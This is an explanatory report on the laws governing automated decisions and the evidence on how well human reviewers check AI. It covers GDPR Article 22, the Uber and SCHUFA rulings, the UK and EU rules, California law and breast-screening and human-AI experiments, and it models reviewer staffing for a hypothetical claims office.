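Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

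The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who does nothing, because Article 22 doesn't cover a decision in which a human took part. Regulators have tried to close this gap with guidance. In 2019 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said that it and its European counterparts expected reviewers to weigh up the system's recommendation, not "routinely" apply it, and to have the "authority and competence" to go against it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) adds that decisions may effectively count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output.

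A 99 per cent approval rate is therefore not a breach in itself, but a company with that rate needs evidence that its reviewers looked at the cases. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal showed in April 2023 how much evidence a court may want. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software detected the suspected fraud and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Its internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's findings.

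Three of the drivers won on this point. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber could not show that the risk team's work in these cases was much more than "purely symbolic". Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, which made human involvement plausible enough.

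The court found only that Uber hadn't proved the employees did anything that mattered, not that they never opened a file. The claims office could easily be in the same position, with eight qualified reviewers, a sensible written procedure and no record of what anyone checked on a particular file. An assessor should pick twenty refusals and ask the office to show which documents the reviewer opened for each one and why she agreed with the AI.

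The largest penalty so far under Article 22 also went to Uber. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €824,990,000 after 171 French drivers complained about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some accounts over ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that passed on the complaints, cites the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

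Uber disputes this, saying that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. In the same report, carried by Euronext, Uber also said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent closures. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

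If the fine stands, even a temporary automated suspension can break the law when it stops someone's income. That matters to the claims office, whose AI settles 1,020 files a day without human review. The fine is less useful for judging the files that reviewers do see, because the regulator found no human involvement and so did not have to decide how much would have been enough.

### Scores that reviewers nearly always follow

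The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on cases in which a person formally decides but a machine's score determines the outcome. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed negative information about a woman to a lender, which refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

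The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, the lender could not explain the score to the applicant because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

Suppose the claims office buys fraud scores from a vendor, and its reviewers refuse 97 of every 100 claims with a high score. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the vendor may be making automated decisions even though a person signs every refusal letter. The evidence to ask for is the share of high-scoring claims that reviewers paid anyway. Showing that the score is accurate wouldn't help the vendor, because the court's test is how heavily others rely on the score.

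The SCHUFA judgment's implications are less clear for an insurer that runs the AI itself and employs the reviewers. In that case, a court can ask directly whether the reviewers' involvement was real, as the Amsterdam court did. British courts may take the judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

### The British test

Britain has made automated decisions easier to take. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive.

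Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. A company that makes significant decisions solely by automated means must tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive information.

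The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though it lets a minister do so by regulation. For now the best guide is the ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), updated in March. The ICO expects the reviewer to have discretion and authority to alter the decision, to be trained in the system's logic and limits, and to take the relevant data into account. The review has to come before the company applies the decision. The reviewer should meet these criteria every time, and the ICO says that "ad hoc spot-checking isn't sufficient".

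Under the draft, some arrangements that companies describe as oversight would not count as meaningful human involvement. Refusing a claim is probably a significant decision, since the ICO lists the denial of insurance among the effects to consider. If the claims office's reviewers examine 180 flagged files properly, those decisions have meaningful human involvement and the other 1,020 do not. Auditing 60 of the 1,020 doesn't change the status of the remaining 960, or of the 60 themselves if the auditors see them after the letters have gone out. A good audit is still worth having, but for the purposes of this test the office has automated 85 per cent of its decisions.

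Having experts design the system doesn't count as involvement either. However, the ICO does not consider a system to be making a decision when it applies a simple rule that a human has set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. A company whose software only matches codes against a list, as Cigna says PxDx does, could argue in Britain that the software makes no decisions. That argument would not work for an AI that has to judge whether a February invoice belongs to a leak.

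The ICO has found reviewers failing the test in recruitment. Most employers told the ICO that their hiring tools only supported managers' decisions, according to its *Meaningful human involvement*. In practice, managers with many applications focused on the candidates the tool scored highly and often rejected low scorers with little or no review. In one case study, the tool marked candidates red, amber or green, and the manager only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had the answers on screen and had been trained to review every score.

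So some decisions in a process can be human and others automated, and customers whose claims are refused are the most likely to get an automated one. An assessor at the claims office should compare how long reviewers spend on files the AI recommends refusing and on files it recommends paying. An average across both could look acceptable even if reviewers spend only a few seconds on each recommended refusal.

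The ICO lets employers choose between real human involvement in every decision and the safeguards for automated decisions. Employers therefore lose fairly little by being honest. A company that has cut its reviewers can admit that the AI decides most cases and offer the safeguards. It may then be in a better legal position than a company that insists its three remaining staff oversee everything.

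The safeguards need staff too, because a customer who asks for human intervention must get someone who can change the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this intervention from human involvement, which comes before the decision. If 5 per cent of the 1,020 customers ask each day, the 51 reviews, at 12 minutes each, will take 612 of the 720 minutes the eight reviewers had left for audits. Alternatively, the office could let the AI pay claims and have a person decide every refusal. If the AI recommends refusing 300 files a day, the reviewers will need 3,600 minutes at 12 minutes each, but they have 2,880.

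All this guidance is still provisional. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) says the ICO must also produce a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on the subject as forthcoming. The recruitment work ended in a list of expectations for employers. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accuse the regulator of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and have threatened legal action. A British company with token reviewers may face a greater risk from customer lawsuits than from the ICO.

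### The EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act

The AI Act describes the reviewer more fully than data protection law does. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can spot anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. It also mentions automation bias by name. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

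Neither article mentions time. A regulator could reasonably read "support" to include enough colleagues and enough minutes per file, but nobody has tested that reading. Yorke examined 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they provide for training and support without establishing whether organisations have enough staff, time or expertise for the checks. The AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their face or other physical features. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Legislators chose not to set a minimum for most high-risk systems.

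An assessor could show a breach of Article 26 with training records, failed tests of unaided skill, or a rule that reviewers need permission to reverse the AI. If the software has no way to override or stop the system, the company that built it is at fault.

None of this is enforceable yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*.

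Even then, many of the staff cuts described so far would fall outside these rules. The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not claims for burst pipes, the moderation of social media posts or a technology company's reviews of its own products.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers content moderation. Users can complain when a platform removes a post, and the platform must decide those complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not by automated means alone. The largest platforms must also publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language, what qualifications they have and how accurate the automated systems are in each language. The Act sets no minimum, but these reports are the obvious place to look for the effect of TikTok's and Meta's cuts on smaller European languages.

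### California's two approaches

California's privacy regulator has issued binding rules that define human involvement. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. Businesses already using this technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Insurance was in an earlier draft but not in the final list, so the rules would not cover the burst-pipe claim.

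A business stays outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret and use the system's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. These requirements are easier to test than whether involvement is "meaningful". A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary fails the second requirement, and one who can only type a comment fails the third. The requirements don't include a minimum review time either, although an assessor could argue that nobody analyses an application and its attachments in forty seconds.

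If the reviewer fails any part of the definition, the business has to notify people that it uses the technology and usually let them opt out. For some decisions, it doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the outcome. Businesses have no enforcement to learn from before the deadline.

California treats health insurance more strictly. SB 1120, a law in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. An insurer can't avoid this requirement by disclosing that it uses AI and offering an appeal.

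The law does not set a staffing level, but it implies one because reviewers need time to consider each case. Cigna's doctors signed 300,000 denials in two months, spending about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, those denials would have taken 25,000 hours, which would have required roughly eighty doctors working full time in those two months. The best evidence of a breach would be access logs showing that clinicians signed denials without opening the patient's record.

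SB 1120 also forbids insurers from basing a denial solely on data about a group of patients, a rule that seems aimed at tools like nH Predict. But federal law generally overrides state rules for private Medicare plans, so California could not have used SB 1120 to protect the patients in that case. The law's AI provisions have not yet led to any well-known penalty.

### Meta's order from the Federal Trade Commission

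Little of data protection law applies to Meta's product reviews, because a decision to launch a feature is not a decision about a particular person. But a 2020 FTC order, which put Meta's $5 billion settlement into effect, requires the company to assess the risks to users' information before it introduces a new or modified product, service or practice. Meta must also document the safeguards and whether the review ended in approval, conditions or rejection. Products that pose a material risk need a fuller written report.

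The order specifies what a review must cover, but it doesn't require a person to carry out each one, so Meta's plan to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments is not in itself a breach. Better evidence of a breach would be a product launched without a documented review, a review that missed a serious risk because the product team's questionnaire didn't cover it, or a safeguard that the team ticked off but never built.

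The FTC did not set the number of reviewers either, but it required Meta to put qualified employees in charge of the privacy programme and to re-evaluate the programme when its operations change. Replacing reviewers with an AI system is surely such a change, so an assessor should ask for the evaluation Meta made before October 2025.

The order's most useful provision bars the independent assessor from relying primarily on management's assertions and requires the assessor to identify the documents, samples, tests and interviews behind each finding. The assessor therefore has good grounds to draw a random sample of the AI's "instant decisions" and have privacy experts decide the same cases without seeing the AI's answers.

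In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had violated the 2020 order, citing gaps that the independent assessor had found. The FTC proposed barring Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme complied. Meta has fought the proposal in court. The allegations predate the new review process, so they are not evidence against it.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

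Most of these laws assume that a competent person with real authority will make the decision better. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this is mostly false. Of the 41 laws and policy documents he surveyed from around the world, twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that staff keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

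Green thinks each approach fails. Companies and agencies can get round a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a superficial reviewer. Giving people real discretion doesn't help much, because they are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as they should have. Judges in several US jurisdictions departed freely from their algorithm's recommendations, but often to detain people it had recommended releasing, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also found that none of the policies defined "meaningful" oversight precisely, and that the things they associated with it were either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to achieve.

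Green also argues that requiring human oversight is harmful when people can't do it well, because it makes a faulty system look safe. When critics worried that an algorithm would dictate child-welfare investigations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials pointed to their staff's discretion. Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged that a risk score was imperfect but allowed it in sentencing because judges could decide how to use it. Having a human involved helped justify these systems and gave vendors and agencies someone else to blame.

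Green wrote about governments, but he notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere, and it closely fits staff cuts. Customers and regulators may accept a cut because they are promised that experts still oversee the AI, but the cut makes that promise harder to keep.

He would keep human oversight and allow algorithms, but require institutions to justify the arrangement before they use it. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

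### The case for individual review

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Call screeners were more likely to depart from the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Green cites the study alongside contrary evidence. The screeners could draw on information besides the score, which suggests that people's ability to catch errors depends on their working conditions. The experiments on checking AI output also suggest that this ability depends on circumstances, since catch rates varied widely with experience and type of error.

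The philosopher Reuben Binns defends individual review on grounds of justice instead. Two people can have identical data and still differ in a way that no rule anticipated, and he argues that treating each of them justly requires a person who can notice the difference. On this view, an institution can't fulfil its duty to treat each person justly by approving a good system in advance. The nine roles for humans that Crootof and colleagues identify support a similar reply, because human involvement that doesn't improve accuracy may still give people reasons for a decision or show them respect.

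These are good reasons to have someone consider a case, but they don't support every arrangement that includes a human. A reviewer with 2.4 minutes a file can't notice what makes a customer's situation unusual, and signing off on a file without opening it shows the customer little respect. Binns's argument may count against the staff cut, since it requires more attention to each case than eight people can give to 1,200 files.

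Green's evidence also has limits. Much of it concerns whether people improve an algorithm's decisions on average, which is a fair test of a policy that promises fewer mistakes. It is less decisive where people and algorithms make different mistakes, because an organisation can then assign each case to whichever handles it better. Some apparent errors are also disagreements about values. A judge who detains more defendants than the algorithm recommends may be biased, or may put more weight on preventing crime.

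The two positions can be combined. Before cutting its team from forty to eight, the claims office could give eight reviewers the planned caseload for a month, plant errors in their files and publish the share they catch. If they caught most of the errors, the office would have the evidence Green asks for and reviewers who can do what Binns wants. If they caught only 30 per cent, the office would learn that its plan was inadequate before letting anyone go.

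No current law described here clearly requires a private insurer to carry out that test. The AI Act comes closest. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some other users, including certain life and health insurers, will have to assess its effects on people's rights. They must describe their human oversight in that assessment, but they don't have to prove that the reviewers catch errors.

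Green's public approval is also hard to apply to a company, which has no electorate. A regulator or an elected staff body could take on the role, but its members might rubber-stamp the evidence as easily as tired reviewers rubber-stamp claims. Approval can also go out of date. A test of a team handling 180 flagged files a day is poor evidence of how well the same team would review 240, so approval should lapse whenever the caseload, the routing threshold or the number of reviewers changes substantially.

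## Deciding how many reviewers are needed, and when none would be better

Evidence that reviewers miss most of an AI's errors can support either hiring more reviewers or cutting them. If eight people catch only 30 per cent of the errors, the office could give them more time or stop using people for the checks they do badly. The choice depends on how many wrong decisions each arrangement leaves and how much harm those decisions do.

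### Less reading and more cancers found

The strongest case for cutting review work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to double reading or to a procedure that used AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the AI procedure. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. On the riskier images the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists saw only after they had looked at the unmarked image.

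*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on two groups of almost the same size, one screened with AI and one without. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2 per cent fewer than the other group's 109,692. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, with no significant rise in false alarms.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. This is mostly a concern with in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The AI group had 68 of these, compared with 45 in the other group, but about half of the extra ones were high-grade and so less likely to be harmless.

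A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after the last screening found nothing. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if it led to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The procedure therefore passed, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, and an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the fall non-significant. The share of cancers that screening found rose significantly, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent.

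This is about as good as evidence for cutting review gets. The amount of reading fell by almost half, and patients were no worse off and possibly better off.

The trial may even have kept more review than it needed. In Lång and colleagues' analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms they read. If nobody had read those images, the AI group would have needed about two thirds fewer readings than it did. It would have missed six of its 244 cancers, but the remaining 238 would still have exceeded the 203 found in the other group. The trial did not test this, but it is a fair challenge to the view that a person must look at everything.

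### What the Swedish trial kept

The risk score was a good guide to which images needed a second reader. About 7 per cent of mammograms scored 10, and they contained 85 per cent of the cancers that radiologists found in the AI group. But at least one radiologist still looked at every image. MASAI did not test anything like the claims office that went from forty reviewers to eight, where the AI settles 1,020 of 1,200 files a day without a reviewer. A 44 per cent reduction in work would have left the office with about 22 reviewers.

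The radiologists were also experienced. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. Lång and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to less experienced readers, so an employer that keeps its cheapest reviewers and lays off its specialists can't rely on this trial.

Before the trial began, the researchers also set a detection rate, 3 cancers per 1,000 women, at which they could stop it. They then waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Neither TikTok nor Meta has published anything comparable about its cuts.

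MASAI's designers tried to use automation bias. They showed radiologists the risk scores, expecting a low score to prevent false alarms and a high one to make radiologists look harder. This seems to have worked, although Lång and colleagues expect that over-reliance could grow as radiologists come to trust the AI. They counted readings rather than measuring time, so the hours saved are an estimate.

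An update to the AI can change the routing. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, found that a newer version of the MASAI software gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the version used in the trial. The newer version was no better at giving the top score to women who later had interval cancers. An office that updates its AI therefore has to measure again which errors reach its reviewers.

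### When a person makes the AI's decisions worse

Adding a person to an AI often gives a worse result than using the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

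The average includes two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
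| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one also can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, so many of her changes to them will be mistakes.

Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options, as claims reviewers do. They gained a little when people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could have been due to chance.

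These results are mainly evidence against having people sign off every output, because in more than 95 per cent of the combinations a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance between people and AI. They showed a small gain, but three are too few to establish that dividing the work helps.

### Results with stronger models

Most of those experiments used older AI that only made predictions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to select 420 papers and extract the results. People working with AI again did better than people alone, but they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, or 0.20 worse when the researchers left out unusual experiments. Results were better in experiments that divided the work between people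 and AI, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed 36 of 40 cases correctly. Most senior physicians got 23 right without it and 33 with it, so they were much more accurate with the AI's help but still less accurate than the AI alone.

Evidence from real patients is weaker. In a study of 461 online urgent-care visits, physicians rated the AI's initial recommendation optimal in 77.1 per cent of visits and the treating doctor's final decision in 67.1 per cent, according to epocrates. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and two of the researchers had ties to K Health, an AI health company, as HCPLive (2025) reports. It is also unknown whether the treating doctors looked at the AI's advice. The doctors adapted better to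 what patients told them during the visit, according to *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (2025).

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) report the most useful experiment for choosing between arrangements. They paid members of the public to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true, with or without GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. In an August 2026 revision, they used the results to project how the arrangements would perform if the AI were GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time, with web search.

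| Arrangement | Correct with GPT-4o | Projected with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| AI decides where it is confident, people decide the rest | 74.9% | 86.7% |

With the stronger model, having people decide everything would lower performance by 3.4 percentage points. Sending 14 per cent of statements to people would improve it by only 0.3 points compared with using no reviewers.

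The projection assumes that people would respond to a given estimate from the new model as they did to one from GPT-4o. The people studied were also amateurs, and a claims specialist might add much more. Their main fault was overconfidence in their own judgement, rather than excessive trust in the AI, and 29 per cent of the statements they called definitely false were true. Reviewers can therefore overturn good decisions by trusting themselves too much, as well as miss bad ones by trusting the AI too much.

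### Comparing designs in the claims office

Suppose the claims office's forty reviewers were wrong on 5 per cent of files, or 60 a day, and the AI is wrong on 4 per cent, or 48 a day. If the eight remaining reviewers sign off every file, they catch 30 per cent of the AI's errors and wrongly change 0.5 per cent of the files it got right. If they review only the 180 flagged files, which contain 70 per cent of the errors, they have more time for each file and catch 80 per cent of the errors in them.

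| Arrangement | AI errors corrected | Correct files spoiled | Wrong files a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty reviewers, no AI | – | – | 60 |
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Eight sign off every file | 14 | 6 | 39 |
| Eight review the flagged files | 27 | 1 | 22 |

On these figures, every arrangement with AI does better than the old one, even with no reviewers. Directing reviewers to selected files works better than having them sign everything, and leaves about a third as many wrong files as there were before the staff cut.

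Sign-off helps here only because the AI still makes a fair number of errors. In general, review reduces errors only if

AI error rate > wrong-change rate ÷ (catch rate + wrong-change rate).

For the eight reviewers signing everything, the threshold is 0.005 ÷ 0.305, or about 1.6 per cent. If the AI improved until it was wrong on only 1 per cent of files, it would make 12 errors a day. The reviewers would correct about four and add about six, leaving 14, so the office would make fewer errors without them.

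The same formula explains why routing works. The flagged files have an error rate of about 19 per cent, far above the threshold, while the rate for the other 1,020 is 1.4 per cent, just below it. Sign-off at 2.4 minutes a file therefore does slightly more harm than good on those 1,020.

Routing is better than sign-off only if the flagged files contain more than about a quarter of the errors. If the AI flagged files at random, the 180 would contain only 15 per cent of the errors, and about 43 wrong files would remain, which is worse than signing off everything. In Yorke's experiment with MPs' questions, one set-up's flags were hardly better than random, so an office has to audit unflagged files to measure what share of the errors its flags catch.

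Slower reviewing matters less than poor flagging. If each flagged file takes 20 minutes, the eight reviewers can finish 144 a day. Even if the AI decides the other 36 flagged files, about 27 wrongly decided files remain.

### When fewer errors do more harm

To account for severity, the office should multiply the number of errors by the average harm each one does. If each error that remains after sign-off does twice as much harm as an old human error, the 39 do as much harm as 78 of the old ones, which is worse than the original 60. The 22 that remain with routing would count as 44, which is still an improvement. Sign-off becomes worse than the old arrangement once its errors are about 1.5 times as harmful as the old ones, and routing once its errors are about 2.7 times as harmful.

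The remaining errors could well do more harm. Forty people make scattered mistakes, while an AI that misreads one type of invoice may refuse every customer who has one. Reviewers may also catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. On the other hand, an AI doesn't get tired or distracted, and some of the worst human errors happen when people are. Only a sample of errors from before and after the cut can show which effect is larger.

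MASAI is a good model for this because Gommers and colleagues counted missed cancers by type as well as in total. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These differences are only descriptive, but they all favour the AI group, so no increase in the dangerous cancers was hidden in the overall figure.

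A change in design can alter the kind of errors as well as the number. In medicine, a system can hide its doubtful predictions and leave the clinician to decide those cases alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) finds that this makes clinicians more accurate overall but causes them to miss more cases of disease. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm. The office should decide how much each kind of error matters before it sees the results, because afterwards the supporters of almost any arrangement can choose weights that favour it.

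### Errors that the checker shares

Having a second AI check the first may not make up for a shortage of reviewers, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. If each AI is wrong on 4 per cent of files and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 0.16 per cent, or about two files a day. Shared mistakes are likely to make the actual figure higher. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap especially among accurate models and models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that errors grow more alike as models become more capable.

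If the correlation between the two models' errors is ρ, and each is wrong at rate *p*, then

share of files both get wrong = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had 15 models judge the same claims and found a correlation of about 0.25. At that level, both of the office's models would be wrong on about 13 files a day instead of two. The checker would still be useful, because the models would disagree on about 70 files, and half of those would contain one of the first AI's errors. Those 70 would be better files for human review than the 180 flagged ones. With a correlation of 0.6, both models would be wrong on about 30 files a day, and no disagreement would reveal those errors. Choosing a checker from a different developer should help, but the office has to measure the correlation on its own files.

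People can also make the same errors as the AI. In the rare-disease study, the AI and both groups of physicians were mostly wrong on the same four cases, and on three cases even after the physicians had the AI's help. If a plumber wrote the wrong date on an invoice, a reviewer who reads only the file will get the date wrong, just as the AI did.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this problem mathematically. A person combines her own evidence with the AI's recommendation without realising that both rest partly on the same facts, so she counts those facts twice. When the overlap is small, an AI-assisted person can do better than either alone. When it is large, the assisted person is never the best choice, and the unaided person is best until the AI improves enough to do better alone. If people never get better at using AI, the AI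 alone eventually does best whatever the overlap. The theory assumes that people go wrong in this specific way, but it fits the experiments reasonably well.

It also suggests that the remaining reviewers would be more useful finding out what the AI can't know. For example, a reviewer checking a plumber's invoice adds more by phoning the plumber than by rereading the invoice. Where reviewers do judge the same file as the AI, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining independent human and AI judgements is more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

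### Open automation or a token signature

If reviewers can't improve the AI's decisions, the office can say openly that the AI makes them, and use its staff for audits and appeals. Suppose the AI refuses 300 claims a day, 24 of them wrongly, and wrongly pays another 24. If 30 per cent of the wrongly refused customers and 10 per cent of the rightly refused ones appeal, reviewers will receive about 35 appeals a day. At 20 minutes each, these will take two people. If they decide every appeal correctly, about 41 of the 48 wrong decisions will remain.

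Having eight people sign every file leaves 39 errors a day, so open automation does nearly as well with a quarter of the staff. The other six reviewers could audit about 180 files a day. If they found one fault that caused a quarter of the AI's errors and had it fixed, they would prevent 12 errors a day, more than all eight prevent by signing.

Being open about the lack of human review also has advantages that don't appear in an error count. A customer who knows that no person has read her claim has a better reason to appeal than one whose letter carries a reviewer's name. Reviewers no longer take the blame for files they had no time to read, and customers who appeal get more of the individual attention that Binns defends.

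Appeals are the weak point of open automation. At the 5 per cent appeal rate that Cigna expected, the claims office would correct about one wrongful refusal a day. Customers who are ill, busy or unsure of the rules are probably the least likely to appeal, and nobody appeals against a payment that is too high. Open automation therefore suits decisions that the office can easily reverse and whose errors the person affected can spot. It suits decisions about cancer treatment badly, because an appeal may come too late. The law also forbids open automation in some cases, such as denials of care on medical grounds in California.

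### A number for the claims office

The office can use different methods for different files. It can openly automate the 1,020 files that the AI settles confidently, have people decide the 180 flagged ones, and keep staff for appeals and audits.

| Work | Minutes a day if flagged files take 12 minutes | Minutes a day if they take 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 180 flagged files | 2,160 | 3,600 |
| 35 appeals | 700 | 700 |
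| Audit of 60 files | 720 | 720 |
| Reviewers needed, at 360 minutes each | 10 | 14 |

Eight reviewers are too few on either assumption, but the office needs far fewer than forty. It could let at least 26 people go and still make far fewer mistakes than before, as long as the flags work and the remaining reviewers are good.

The office can check whether one more reviewer is worth the cost. At 20 minutes a file, she can decide 18 flagged files a day. These contain about 3.4 errors, and she prevents about 2.6 after subtracting the few she introduces. If she costs £250 a day, she is worth hiring when an average error costs more than about £100. If the flagged files are already covered and she reviews 30 unflagged files a day instead, she prevents only about one error every five days, even if she still catches 80 per cent of them. She is then worth hiring only if an average error costs more than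 about £1,300. The office would probably stop hiring at that point for files about burst pipes, but should probably keep hiring for files about cancer treatment.

Reviewers may also be able to save time on a file by judging only the parts where their view matters. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) split the review of scientific papers into ten aspects and used AI assessments for most of them. Its predictions were as good with human judgements on three well-chosen aspects as with human judgements on all ten. The human judgements came from existing reviews, so nobody actually worked this way. But a claims office could try it by asking a specialist only whether the February invoice belongs to the leak, and letting the AI add up the repair costs.

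## Cutting in stages and knowing when to reverse

The estimate that the claims office needs up to 14 reviewers depends on figures that nobody knows before the AI starts work, such as how many of its errors are in the flagged files. If the office dismisses 26 people at once and the figures turn out wrong, it will have lost the people it needs to fix the problem. Cutting in stages, with a test before each new cut, is safer.

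### A plan for the claims office

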